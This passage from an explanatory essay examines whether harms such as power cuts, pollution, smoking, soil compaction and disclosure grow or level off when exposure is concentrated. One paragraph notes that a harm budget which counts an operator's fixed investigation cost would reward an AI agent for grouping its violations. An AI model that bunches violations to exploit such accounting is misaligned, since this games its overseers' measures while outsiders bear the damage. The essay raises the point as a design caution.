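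Most of the difference must therefore come from later hours costing less than earlier ones. Each additional hour adds about $1,580 between five minutes and 2 hours, about $690 from 2 to 8 hours, and about $390 from 8 to 24 hours. One likely reason is that a 24-hour interruption includes a night, when many businesses would have been shut anyway. Some of the steep early rise may also come from losses like the bakery's cream, which occur once per interruption but not immediately. The researchers didn't ask about interruptions between five minutes and 2 hours long, so we can't tell from their figures whether the early rise reflects a sudden loss after, say, half an hour or a high hourly cost.

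This affects how much a regulator can learn from the two indices. If every interruption cost $F$ plus $a$ for each minute, the average customer's yearly cost would be

$$F \times \text{SAIFI} + a \times \text{SAIDI},$$

and nothing else about the pattern would matter. With later hours cheaper than earlier ones, it does matter. Eleven interruptions of 8 hours cost a business $84,788. Eight interruptions of 2 hours and three of 24 hours also make eleven interruptions and 88 hours, but cost $70,202. Limits on both indices would treat these two years as equal.

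### Different customers on the same line

The table's figures for the average business combine customers with quite different losses. When Larsen and colleagues asked non-residential customers what a momentary interruption would cost them, 48 per cent of the answers were zero, compared with 21 per cent for a 2-hour interruption and 8 per cent for a 24-hour one. They give the example of a school, which may lose nothing when the lights flicker, and a large factory, which may have to restart its equipment and processes.

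For the school, 288 interruptions of five minutes might be harmless, while a full day without power would close it. For the factory, the same 288 interruptions could be the worst possible year, so no division of the minutes suits both. Average harm is lower with one long interruption because the customers who lose money from short interruptions lose enough to outweigh the many who lose nothing. A utility that knew which lines served factories could do better than any rule based on the average, if its equipment let it treat the lines differently.

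The evidence for a fixed cost is also less clear among households than the fitted figures suggest. In the raw survey averages, a household would pay $7.66 to avoid a 2-hour interruption and $31.72 to avoid an 8-hour one. That is $3.83 and $3.97 per hour, so the hourly cost doesn't fall between the two. It is far higher for a momentary interruption, which a household would pay $2.26 to avoid even though it lasts at most five minutes, and lower for a full day, at $2.28 per hour. Households may mind having to reset their clocks, and then mind each hour about equally until they have adapted or gone elsewhere.

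Some features of the survey could make the later hours of an interruption look less costly than they are. Households answered yes or no to prices of at most $120, and 27 per cent would have paid that much to avoid a 24-hour interruption, so Larsen and colleagues treat the costs they derive from these answers as a lower bound. Many businesses gave the round figure of $5,000, and a manager who gives the same round figure for 8 hours and for 24 makes the last 16 hours appear free. The researchers also received only 35 of the 483 responses they hoped for from the largest electricity users (those with an average demand above 5,000 kilowatts), whose losses vary the most. These problems seem unlikely to overturn an elevenfold difference between five-minute and day-long interruptions, but they could partly explain why the difference between 8 hours and 24 is much smaller.

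### Do the costs of repeated interruptions add up?

Multiplying the cost of one interruption by twelve assumes that the twelfth costs as much as the first. The researchers didn't test this, since they asked only about single interruptions. Planners make the same assumption when they use the answers for repeated events. According to Berkeley Lab's *The Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator* (2026), users enter both the duration and the frequency of interruptions.

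Some evidence suggests that a power interruption does more harm when it follows another. Households that had lost power in the previous 12 months would pay $56.85 to avoid a 24-hour interruption, compared with $46.08 for households that had not. Larsen and colleagues suggest that recent experience may make people more aware of the costs or less willing to put up with another interruption. If the second explanation is right, adding up single-event costs understates the harm of spreading outage time over several interruptions. But households with unreliable power may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how repeated interruptions affect the same household.

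Businesses might respond in the opposite direction. A factory that lost power 288 times in a year, or about every 30 hours, would surely buy batteries long before the year ended. Its total cost would then be the price of the batteries plus its losses before they arrived, probably well below $157,824 for a small firm. A firm can also make up some lost production with overtime, and the survey counts only the production the firm can't recover plus the cost of recovering the rest. Two lost hours are easier to make up than 24, at least while outages are rare.

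The harm also depends on how the interruptions are spaced. If all 288 came within two days, a plant that needs an hour to restart might never get going between them. The utility would record 288 incidents, but the plant would have something close to a single 48-hour shutdown, with one restart at the end.

The figures also don't justify saving up several years of interruptions for one large blackout. The survey's cost estimates only cover interruptions of up to 24 hours and assume a local fault. When the researchers described an interruption of up to three days across a 20-mile radius, most households said they would move at least some of the family to a place with power, and most businesses said they would shut down. Larsen and colleagues warn that such blackouts also hurt customers who still have electricity, because their own suppliers and buyers have lost it. SAIDI would count a minute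 of such a blackout the same as a minute of a short, local interruption.

### An older curve with a least-harm duration

Earlier estimates for the same calculator gave a different answer for businesses. Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell (2015), in *Updated Value of Service Reliability Estimates for Electric Utility Customers*, combined 34 datasets from surveys that ten utilities had carried out between 1989 and 2012. They divided businesses into those using more and less than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. In dollars of 2013, a total of 48 hours without power would have cost an average business in each group:

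| Length of each interruption | Number of interruptions | Larger businesses | Small businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | $854,592 | $31,056 |
| 4 hours | 12 | $473,496 | $22,560 |
| 8 hours | 6 | $504,498 | $28,140 |
| 16 hours | 3 | $496,446 | $27,165 |

For businesses, the cost per hour is lowest when an interruption lasts about four hours. Merging one-hour interruptions into four-hour ones saves a great deal, but merging those into eight-hour ones loses some of the saving, raising costs by about 7 per cent for larger businesses and 25 per cent for small ones. For households, the cost per hour kept falling up to 16 hours.

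The larger businesses in these estimates come close to the textbook case of a fixed cost plus harm that accelerates. A momentary interruption cost them $12,952, about a third of the cost of a four-hour one. The cost rose by about $5,100 an hour during the second half-hour and by about $11,200 an hour between the fourth and eighth hours. Sullivan and colleagues don't explain the acceleration. Spoilage could produce it if many firms had stock that survived four hours but not eight, as the bakery's cream survives one hour but not two.

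The newer estimates deserve more weight for long interruptions. In the older data, only 2 or 3 per cent of observations covered interruptions longer than 12 hours, and about half of the data came from surveys at least 15 years old. The utilities had also asked about different situations in different regions and years, so Sullivan and colleagues could not separate the effects of place and time. The recent surveys used the same questions for everyone and included 24 hours as one of the four standard durations.

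The equations that researchers choose can also create or remove a minimum. A 2009 model predicted that the total cost of an interruption would fall after eight hours, which is absurd, and Sullivan and colleagues replaced it. In the 2026 model, the equation for customers who lose anything makes cost proportional to a power of duration. A given customer's cost per hour must therefore steadily fall, steadily rise or stay constant as the interruption lengthens, so this part of the model could not have produced a minimum at four hours even if one existed.

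The raw averages, which don't depend on that equation, also fall with duration, from $1,669 an hour for a 2-hour interruption to $965 for 8 hours and $553 for 24. The recent surveys didn't cover 4-hour interruptions, which had the lowest hourly cost in the older estimates. Four hours could still cost less per hour than eight, but it is very unlikely to have the lowest hourly cost overall. To match the 24-hour rate, a 4-hour interruption would have to cost no more than $2,212 in total, and a 2-hour one already costs $3,337.

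### Data breaches and investigations

Data breaches probably have a similar mixture of costs. A company that loses customer records has to find the hole in its security, close it and take legal advice, whether the thief copied a thousand records or a million. Letters to the affected customers cost more the more of them there are. A common way to estimate how such a cost depends on size is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of both:

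$$\log C = \alpha + \beta \log R,$$

where $C$ is the cost of a breach and $R$ the number of records lost. The slope $\beta$ is the elasticity, the percentage by which the cost rises when the number of records rises by 1 per cent. If $\beta$ is below one, the cost per record falls with size, and dividing a breach into $k$ equal ones multiplies the total cost by $k^{1-\beta}$. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a hundred small breaches would cost ten times as much as one large breach of the same total size. For comparison, the cost of power cuts to businesses between 2 and 24 hours in the 2026 figures has an elasticity of about 0.55.

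An elasticity below one doesn't prove there is a fixed cost, because the fitted curve passes through zero and the cost per record keeps falling. If the true cost is $F + aR$, the elasticity is $aR/(F + aR)$, which rises with the size of the breach. With a fixed cost of $100,000 and $1 per record, it is 0.09 at 10,000 records and 0.91 at a million. An estimate from small breaches would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of merging large ones. Such a regression also compares different companies, and those that lose a million records may have better lawyers or stricter regulators than those that lose a thousand.

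The company's costs are only part of the harm. Someone whose bank details leak is no better off because other people's details leaked in the same theft. If each person's loss is independent of the others, the damage to customers is proportional to the number of people affected. One large theft then costs the company less than several smaller ones affecting the same number of people, but does customers just as much harm.

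The cost of responding to an AI agent's violations raises the same difficulty. Suppose an operator stops its agent after every violation and spends $50,000 investigating, while each violation does $100 of damage to other people. Ten separate violations cost $501,000, and ten in a single episode cost $51,000. The saving goes to the operator, and the people harmed are no better off. The operator could also reduce the fixed cost by investigating once a month instead of after each incident, though a dangerous fault might then go undetected for weeks. A factory has less control over what it costs to restart a furnace. When the fixed cost $F$ is largely the cost of investigating, part of it reflects how cautious the operator has chosen to be. A designer who includes it in the harm function will reward the agent for grouping its violations, even where the damage to outsiders is convex.

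## Which harms level off as exposure grows?

Once the cream in the bakery's cold room has spoiled, a longer power cut does it no more harm. Many harms level off for similar reasons. A poison may already have pushed the body's response close to its limit, the thing being damaged may already be ruined, or everyone may already have suffered the harm. Researchers have measured this flattening for polluted air, cigarette smoke and farm soil. The curves differ, and the differences matter when trying to reduce harm by concentrating exposure.

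### Two curves for the same deaths

Fine particulate matter, or PM2.5, consists of airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. The two alternative curves that Goodkind and colleagues compare come from Krewski and colleagues, who estimated in 2009 how death rates in a large American Cancer Society study rose with PM2.5 concentration.

Let $r(C)$ be a person's risk of dying in a year when the air contains $C$ micrograms of particles per cubic metre. The two formulas are

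$$r(C) = r_0\,e^{bC} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(C) = k\,C^{\beta},$$

where $r_0$ and $k$ stand for everything else that affects the risk, such as age and smoking. The fitted values are $b = 0.00583$ and $\beta = 0.0827$. To compare two concentrations, epidemiologists divide the risk at the higher one by the risk at the lower one, which gives the hazard ratio. Under the exponential formula the ratio is $e^{b(C_2 - C_1)}$, so it depends only on the difference between the concentrations. Under the power formula it is $(C_2/C_1)^{\beta}$, so it depends only on their proportion. A rise of 10 micrograms then has these effects:

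| Rise in concentration | Hazard ratio, exponential formula | Hazard ratio, power formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 1.060 | 1.095 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.060 | 1.059 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.060 | 1.034 |

Under the power formula, which gives the concave curve, cleaning the air from 6 micrograms to 5 lowers a resident's risk of death by 1.5 per cent, while cleaning it from 21 to 20 lowers the risk by only 0.4 per cent. Under the exponential formula, which gives the convex curve, each improvement lowers the risk by about 0.6 per cent. So if the concave curve is right, the same reduction in pollution benefits each resident more in places that are already cleaner.

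The power curve flattens but has no upper limit, since every doubling of the concentration raises the risk by another 5.9 per cent. It can't hold down to zero concentration, because it implies that nobody would die in perfectly clean air. Krewski and colleagues had few data at very low concentrations, and Goodkind and colleagues accept that the true curve may be convex there.

### What a regulator should do under each curve

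Goodkind and colleagues tested the two curves in an imaginary region of 750 by 500 kilometres, divided into 600 squares. Each square both emits particles and receives them from the others. They copied the population from a strip of the American Midwest and invented the emissions, giving more populous squares higher emissions on average. A standard model of how wind disperses a plume of smoke then showed how much each square's emissions added to the concentration in every other square. In each of 1,000 runs, with different emissions and clean-up costs, they looked for the set of cuts with the greatest net benefit, valuing each life saved at $8.43 million. The typical results were:

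| | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in total emissions | 22% | 38% |
| Average concentration breathed (12.2 before) | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Deaths avoided per year | 4,000 | 8,950 |
| Net benefit | $12.8 billion | $26.5 billion |

A uniform limit on concentration, which mainly forces cuts from sources that affect the dirtiest squares, did worse under both curves. The best such limit avoided 5,900 deaths a year under the power curve and 2,700 under the exponential curve.

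Even under the power curve, the best plan cut emissions more in populous squares, by 51 per cent in the most populous tenth and 22 per cent in the least populous tenth. Clean squares tend to have few residents, so a large improvement for each resident may still save few lives. The order of the sources, from most to least harmful, was almost the same under both curves. The shape of the curve changed how much the regulator should cut, but where to cut depended mostly on where people lived.

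Under the power curve, one factory's emissions cut also makes the next factory's cut save more lives, because it moves the air downwind to a steeper part of the curve. Under the exponential curve, the first cut makes the second save slightly fewer lives. Goodkind and colleagues calculate that at typical American concentrations the first effect is 10 to 60 times as strong as the second. Cuts reinforce each other in the same way for any harm that levels off. A modest reduction from a high level achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from the last units removed.

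### What recent studies say about the particle curve

Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve in fairly clean air. Williams, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert perspectives on exposure-response functions for urban health policy*, summarise a workshop on the evidence. American studies give a nearly straight line, while European and Canadian ones give a concave curve, and a joint analysis with harmonised methods narrowed the difference only slightly. Williams and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not yet strong enough to abandon the straight line in estimates of long-term harm, but they encourage researchers to test how much other shapes would change the estimates.

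Some newer results show almost no rise in harm between middle and high exposure. *The potential role of dietary patterns in modifying the association* (2026) divides elderly people in Hong Kong into three groups by their long-term exposure to PM2.5. Compared with the least exposed third, the middle third had 1.31 times the death rate and the most exposed third 1.30 times. For deaths from circulatory disease, the ratio was 1.57 in both groups. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points or more, so some further increase between the middle and top groups is possible, but if risk rose in a straight line with exposure, we would expect a clear increase.

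A steep start to the curve may also reflect who lives in clean places more than how the body responds to particles. *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort* (Hess and Chan, 2025) compared 2.8 million older Americans who died in 2015 or 2016 with ten times as many who were still alive. In the tenth of the data with the cleanest air, the odds of death rose by 1.3 per cent with each extra microgram. When ethnic groups were analysed separately, the increase appeared only among Native Americans, whose odds rose by 11 per cent if they qualified for Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes, and by 21 per cent if they did not. Without the Native American group, the association was no longer statistically significant. Hess and Chan suggest three possible explanations, none of which requires a saturated biological pathway: members of this group may be more sensitive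 to particles, other local conditions may vary along with the particles, or the pollution estimates for the mountainous West may be wrong.

Particles also differ in how harmful they are. *Carbonaceous Components Underlying Wildfire Smoke PM2.5-Associated Mortality in Older U.S. Adults* (2026) reports that an extra microgram of particles from wildfire smoke raised the death rate by 3.2 per cent, against 0.9 per cent for other particles, and that the curve for smoke was steep below about half a microgram. If the mixture changes as air gets dirtier, a curve drawn through clean and dirty places reflects changes in both the amount and the type of particles.

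Studies of daily changes are more useful than these long-term averages for deciding whether to concentrate a town's pollution into fewer days. *Short-term associations between ambient air pollution and cardiovascular disease mortality* (2026) covers 11 years in the Chinese city of Nanning. It finds that the risk of cardiovascular death rose sharply with PM2.5 at first, then more slowly above about 50 micrograms. On such a curve, one day at 100 micrograms and one almost clean day would cause fewer deaths than two days at 50. *Short-term health impacts of air pollution in Canada* (2026) also shows a curve that bends more at low concentrations of PM2.5, but the uncertainty is wide, especially for deaths from respiratory disease. This evidence only weakly supports deliberately concentrating pollution into fewer days.

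The choice of curve can change official estimates considerably. Lehtomäki, Aasvang and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of disease attributable to PM2.5 at low exposure levels*, calculated how many deaths particles caused in Norway in 2016, when the average resident breathed about 5 micrograms per cubic metre. A straight line gave 1,448 deaths, and a concave curve much like the power formula gave 41 per cent more. For an imaginary Norway with an average of 30 micrograms, the concave curve gave 46 per cent fewer deaths than the straight line. The researchers had made the two agree at 10 micrograms, so the concave curve lies above the line in cleaner air and below it in dirtier air. They also found that their concave curve flattens too much at high concentrations, compared with more flexible curves that other researchers fitted to studies from across the whole range of exposure.

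Some of the flattening at high pollution levels is an assumption. *Meteorologically Driven Changes in Future Global Air Quality* (2026) uses a model called Fusion, which largely follows the exponential formula at concentrations typical of the United States today. Its slope declines at higher concentrations because its designers wanted to keep the predicted risks biologically plausible. Much of the evidence that the curve flattens at very high doses comes from smokers.

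### One cigarette a day and twenty

Smoking one cigarette a day carries much more than a twentieth of the extra risk of heart disease that comes from smoking 20. *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke* (Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues, 2018) combined 141 studies that had followed generally healthy people and recorded who fell ill or died. Men who smoked one cigarette a day had 1.48 times the risk of coronary heart disease of men who had never smoked, and men who smoked 20 had 2.04 times the risk. One cigarette a day therefore carried 46 per cent of the extra risk of 20 (0.48 compared with 1.04). For women the figure was 31 per cent. If the risk rose in proportion to the number of cigarettes, both figures would be 5 per cent.

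Twenty men who each smoke one cigarette a day therefore together have about nine times the extra risk of one man who smokes twenty a day. This compares people with different long-term habits, so it does not show whether a smoker would benefit from smoking the week's cigarettes in one day.

Few people smoke exactly one cigarette a day, and the figure for them is partly an extrapolation. Hackshaw and colleagues fitted a curve to the smoking categories in each study, counting people who smoked one to five a day as smoking three, for example, and read off the risk at one cigarette a day. The middle half of the estimates ran from 24 to 56 per cent for men and from 2 to 46 per cent for women. They also adjusted for heavy smokers inhaling less from each cigarette, which would otherwise make the curve look flatter than the real response to smoke.

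Because the risk levels off, smokers who cut down may still face much of it. Men who smoked five cigarettes a day had 57 per cent of the extra heart risk of men who smoked 20. Hackshaw and colleagues therefore advise smokers to quit instead of smoking less.

The same smoke does not level off for every disease. Pope, Burnett and colleagues (2011), in *Lung Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality Associated with Ambient Air Pollution*, followed 794,784 American adults for about six years. Compared with people who had never smoked, current smokers had these relative risks of death:

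| Cigarettes per day | Cardiovascular disease | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 1.58 | 10.4 |
| 18–22 | 2.42 | 19.9 |
| 38–42 | 2.37 | 30.6 |
| 43 or more | 2.17 | 39.2 |

Cardiovascular risk stops rising at about 20 cigarettes a day, but the risk of lung cancer roughly doubles between that level and the heaviest smoking. Pope and colleagues described the extra risk of each disease as proportional to the dose raised to a power, 0.27 for cardiovascular disease and 0.74 for lung cancer. By the formula applied to data breaches, dividing a fixed dose equally among 20 people multiplies the total extra risk by $20^{1-0.27}$, or about 9, for cardiovascular disease, but by only about 2 for lung cancer. The benefit of concentrating the dose therefore depends heavily on which disease one counts.

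Pope and colleagues call the lung-cancer curve nearly linear, a description that fits the data for heavy smokers better than for light ones. People who smoked three or fewer cigarettes a day had a relative risk of 10.4, compared with about 3.7 on the fitted curve. Their extra risk was already half that of people who smoked about 20 a day. Some of these light smokers may have smoked more heavily in earlier years. The two diseases differ most clearly above 20 cigarettes a day.

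Smith and Peel (2010), in *Mind the Gap*, discuss a single curve for cardiovascular deaths that runs from outdoor air through second-hand smoke to active smoking and is much steeper at low doses. The curve would explain why city air seems so dangerous compared with smoking, given how few particles people inhale from it. By Pope and colleagues' estimates, someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day inhales 240 milligrams of particles daily, over a thousand times as much as someone breathing air with 10 micrograms per cubic metre. However, the curve treats all these particles as equally toxic, and Pope and colleagues' data include no observations between the heaviest exposure to second-hand smoke, about 0.9 milligrams a day, and the lightest active smoking, 18 milligrams a day.

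A saturated pathway in the heart or blood vessels would produce a curve like this. But researchers inferred the curve's shape from counts of illness and death and did not observe such a pathway directly, so saturation is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

### The first wheel does most of the damage

Soil compaction levels off because a tractor wheel's first pass closes most of the spaces that hold air and water, leaving little for later passes to compress. According to *controlled traffic*, an overview of the farming method of that name, about 80 per cent of wheel compaction occurs on the first pass. University of Wisconsin Extension's *Controlling Traffic, Controlling Compaction*, which relays advice from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, gives 80 to 85 per cent.

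If a fully compacted strip of field counts as one unit of damage and the first pass does 0.8 units, ten passes along ten fresh strips do 8 units, while ten passes along the same strip can't do more than 1. Farmers can therefore limit the damage by driving every machine along the same lanes each year and keeping off the ground between them. When Virginia Tech measured soil compaction on two farms in Blackstone, Virginia, in 2023, the growers had been working this way since 2018. Wheels also grip better on compacted soil, so the tractor wastes less energy.

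The lanes can still reduce the harvest. Farmers Weekly's *Trial shows how to slash the cost of soil compaction* describes an experiment that compared permanent lanes, random driving and low-pressure tyres, each with deep cultivation, shallow cultivation or none. The uncultivated plots yielded on average a tonne per hectare less than the others. The researchers blamed compaction in the wheel tracks, which cultivation could break up on the other plots. Yield results elsewhere conflict, and *controlled traffic* lists this among the reasons farmers hesitate to adopt the method. It suggests that fine-textured soils in wetter regions probably benefit most. The first-pass figure is therefore better evidence about the soil than about crop yields.

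Concentrating passes is also different from concentrating weight. A farmer might make one trip with a very heavy trailer instead of ten with a light one, but a heavier axle compacts the soil to a greater depth. Penn State Extension's *avoiding soil compaction* lists axle load as the first thing to consider, because compaction near the surface is temporary while deep compaction is virtually permanent. Even hard winters that freeze the ground more than a metre deep don't undo it. Damage can therefore be convex in the load even when it is concave in the number of passes.

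Permanent lanes only help if there is undamaged ground to protect. On a field that tractors have crossed at random for decades, most of the soil may already be almost as damaged as it can get. One more random pass then does little harm, and a farmer who switches to fixed lanes will see little improvement until the soil between them has recovered. Someone who measured only the damage from that extra pass might conclude that it hardly matters where people drive.

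Similarly, rangers in a busy park ask visitors to keep to the marked trail because it is already bare. But where very few people walk, the usual advice is to spread out so that no patch of plants gets more footsteps than it can recover from. Both pieces of advice make sense if the harm to plants has the threshold and ceiling described earlier: a few footsteps do no lasting damage, the next few kill the plants, and the rest fall on bare earth. Spreading out can keep ten walkers a year below the threshold, but not ten thousand. It doesn't offer the same protection from heavy tractors, which do most of their damage on the first pass.

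### A secret that everyone already knows

The disclosure of a secret can serve as a reasoned example, with invented numbers, of a harm that runs out of people to reach. Suppose that an automated receptionist at a village surgery sometimes reveals a patient's diagnosis, and that each time a random 100 of the 1,000 villagers get to hear it. The first disclosure informs 100 people. The second informs about 90, because about ten of its listeners already know. After $n$ disclosures, the expected number who know is

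$$1000\,(1 - 0.9^n),$$

which is 651 after ten disclosures and 995 after fifty. This is the same kind of curve as $1 - e^{-x}$, the saturating function in the earlier table.

If harm is proportional to the number of villagers who know, fifty disclosures about one patient cause 995 units of harm, while one disclosure about each of fifty patients causes 5,000. Concentrating the disclosures cuts the total by a factor of about five, but it exposes one patient to the entire village.

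The result depends on counting whole secrets. Suppose instead that the system leaks single digits of four-digit PINs, and that a thief with a stolen card gets three attempts. The thief's chance of success is 0.03 per cent with no digits known, and rises to 0.3, 3, 30 and finally 100 per cent as each digit leaks. Leaking all four digits of one customer's PIN lets the thief into that account every time, while leaking one digit from each of four customers' PINs gives an expected 0.012 thefts if the thief has all four cards. The harm from disclosure is convex until the secret is complete, then saturates. A budget that limits leaked digits would need the opposite treatment from one that limits how often the receptionist repeats a diagnosis.

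A ceiling on harm also lasts only until someone restores what was lost. Once a village knows a person's diagnosis, it can't be made secret again, but a company can change a leaked password. If the company changes its password every Monday, five leaks of the current password within one week expose one password, while one leak in each of five weeks exposes five.

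## Does habituation make concentrated harms lighter?

In chapter 8 of *The Prince* (c. 1513), Niccolò Machiavelli advises anyone who seizes a state to work out which injuries he has to inflict and then inflict them "all at one stroke". His example is Agathocles, whose soldiers killed the senators and the richest citizens of Syracuse on a single morning. Machiavelli argues that people resent such injuries less because they suffer them only briefly, whereas a ruler who harms his subjects a little every day never lets them feel safe.

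Machiavelli doesn't hold the total number of violations fixed, as a budget does. He warns that cruelties that start out few tend to multiply, so a ruler who spreads them out also does more harm overall. He also measures harm by the resentment that might unseat the ruler. Killing the senators of Syracuse on the same day did not make their deaths any less harmful to them.

For a fixed total, his advice could still be right for either of two reasons. People may feel a continuing harm less as it goes on, so that a pause would make it feel as bad as it did at first. Or they may mind one large loss less than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas in studies involving vacuum cleaners and tax bills.

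### Breaks from an unpleasant noise

In 2008 Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis, who study consumer behaviour, reported that a break makes an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a vacuum cleaner, more irritating when it resumes, and makes a pleasant one more enjoyable. *Believe it or not, it's interruption* summarises their six studies, which used experiences such as listening to noises or songs and sitting in a massage chair. People nevertheless chose to have breaks in the unpleasant experiences and preferred to avoid them in the pleasant ones. Nelson told a newspaper that people adapt to many experiences while they are happening, and that a break lets the adaptation wear off. Maclean's repeats this explanation in *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*.

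Suppose a noise causes 10 units of irritation in its first minute and one unit less in each later minute, until it levels off at 4. Twenty unbroken minutes cause 101 units. If a pause halfway through lets the listener recover completely, the same twenty minutes cause 122. The pause delays the second half of the noise without shortening it, so the listener goes through the worst minutes twice. The calculation leaves out any benefit of the pause, such as the chance to finish a phone call, which a listener might reasonably consider worth some extra irritation.

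The best-known follow-up, by the same researchers, is about enjoyment. *Enhancing the Television‐Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* (Nelson, Meyvis and Galak, 2009) reports six more studies. In one, 87 students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, half with commercials and half without, and then compared it with another sitcom, *Happy Days*. Those who saw the commercials preferred *Taxi*, and the others preferred *Happy Days*. The quality of the commercials made no difference, and other kinds of interruption had the same effect. The effect disappeared among people who adapt less, and for programmes to which viewers don't adapt.

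Those exceptions support the explanation, because a break can't undo adaptation that never happened. They also mean we can't assume the effect for a new kind of harm without checking that its victims adapt. The experiences in these studies were mild, short and voluntary, so the studies are poor evidence about a year of noise. They are good evidence that twelve five-minute bursts of robot noise could annoy a resident more than one continuous hour.

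*Anticipating Adaptation to Products* (2008) offers an explanation, based on shopping, for why people choose breaks that make things worse. Buyers often overestimate how long they will enjoy a product because their beliefs about how enjoyment fades, though roughly correct, don't come to mind unprompted. Drawing buyers' attention to how long they would own the product brought those beliefs to mind and changed their choices. If a town asked residents whether they would prefer noise all at once or with breaks, it would learn what they expect to feel, which may differ from what they would feel.

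### One tax bill or two

The idea that one large loss hurts less than several small ones comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have or expect. They become less sensitive as the amounts grow, so the difference between $10 and $20 seems greater than that between $110 and $120. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, worked out what this implies for combinations of events.

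Let $v$ be the value that someone attaches to a change, and write $L(x) = -v(-x)$ for the pain of losing $x$. Economists call $v$ convex over losses, because they plot value. Plotted as harm, the same curve is concave and starts at zero so, as with any such harm,

$$L(x + y) < L(x) + L(y),$$

and people should prefer to take their losses together. Thaler gives credit cards as an example, since they pool many small payments into one monthly bill.

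Concentrating losses reduces the pain only modestly if the curve bends as little as later estimates suggest. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimates that the pain of losing an amount $x$ is proportional to $x^{0.88}$ for a typical participant. By that formula, losing $100 and then $50 hurts 8 per cent more than losing $150 at once, and twelve equal losses hurt 35 per cent more than one loss of the same total. These differences are much smaller than the threefold difference in what power cuts cost businesses.

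Thaler tested the prediction by asking 87 statistics students at Cornell University which of two men was more upset. Mr A receives a letter from the federal tax authority saying that he owes $100, and on the same day a letter from the state authority saying that he owes $50. Mr B receives one letter, for $150. Sixty-six students chose Mr A, 14 chose Mr B and 7 saw no difference.

A concave curve would explain this result, but so would a fixed cost per incident. Opening a second official letter and learning of a second mistake may be unpleasant whatever the sum, even though Thaler told the students that neither mistake had other repercussions. The students were also guessing at the feelings of two imaginary men. In a footnote, Thaler concedes that someone who learns of two losses separately may be unable to combine them.

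### Two losses on the same day or two weeks apart

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) described pairs of losses and asked people whether someone would be happier if both happened on the same day or a week or two apart. If losses are easier to add up when they happen close together, and adding them up reduces the pain, people should choose the same day. Respondents mostly preferred the losses apart, which suggests that they expected one loss to make them more sensitive to the next.

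Linville and Fischer (1991), in *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events*, found the same preference for keeping bad events apart. They proposed that people cope with losses using resources, such as emotional energy and the support of friends, that are depleted by use and recover with time. Someone who suffers two losses in one week must cope with both using the same limited supply, which could recover between losses if they were a month apart.

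Suppose a household can cover $300 of unexpected expenses a month from savings that it then replaces, and each dollar beyond this causes one unit of hardship. Two $250 repairs cause 200 units of hardship in the same month and none in different months. Two $2,000 repairs cause 3,700 units in the same month and 3,400 in different months. Spacing the larger repairs reduces hardship by only 8 per cent, so the reserve matters most for losses of about its own size.

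The results for Thaler's tax bills and these pairs of losses are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the two comparisons varied different things. The students compared one bill with two bills on the same day, so only the number of incidents differed. Thaler and Johnson kept the number at two and changed the timing. A person could consistently prefer a single bill of $150, but want some time between the bills if there have to be two. On this evidence, merging two incidents into one reduces the pain, but moving separate incidents closer together increases it.

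The pattern may also depend on what people lose. When they lose time rather than money, people tend to want small losses kept apart and large ones combined, which the simple curve can't explain. All these answers are forecasts or judgements about other people, so they could be as mistaken as people's wish for a break from the vacuum cleaner. To find out whether recovery time helps, researchers have to measure the effects of repeated exposure.

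### Two weeks of short nights

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, kept 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Three groups spent eight, six or four hours a night in bed for two weeks, and a fourth went three nights without sleep. The six-hour and four-hour groups did steadily worse on tests of attention and memory. By the end of the two weeks, their scores had fallen as far as those of people who had gone one or two nights without sleep.

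A sixth short night therefore does more damage than the first. If each adds one unit to the next day's impairment and the sleeper never catches up, fourteen in a row cause $1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105$ units over the fortnight, compared with 14 units if the nights are far enough apart for a full recovery. The numbers are invented and real impairment needn't grow so regularly, but a harm that is tolerable once can become serious when the victim has no time to recover.

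The participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose during the first few days and then changed little, while their test scores kept getting worse. The ratings also did not distinguish people who had four hours in bed from those who had six, although the four-hour group performed worse. An employer who judged night shifts by asking staff how tired they felt would conclude that they had got used to the work.

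Diary studies of everyday stress also fit poorly with the idea that repetition makes troubles easier to bear. People who face many stresses, mostly of the same kind, report particularly bad moods. The repetition may wear them down, or hard circumstances, such as caring for a sick relative, may cause both the repeated stresses and the bad moods.

### Feeling less harm and noticing less harm

Habituation reduces the total harm when the harm is annoyance, because someone who no longer feels annoyed is no longer harmed. It doesn't reduce harms like hearing damage or slower reactions while driving, where the unpleasant feeling is only a warning. Losing that warning may prolong the damage, because the victim no longer has a reason to move away or complain.

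A harm doesn't get smaller when an observer gets used to it. If an inspector stops recording small breaches because she sees them every day, the records improve but the people harmed are no better off. Her habituation can also do harm if it makes her slower to act on the next breach, which may be a large one. Spreading violations over many small incidents then does additional harm that isn't counted in the damage from any of them.

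Hospitals have studied this as alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range, and most of these alarms call for no action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* mentions a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths, though "alarm-related" would also cover deaths involving alarms that failed or that somebody had switched off.

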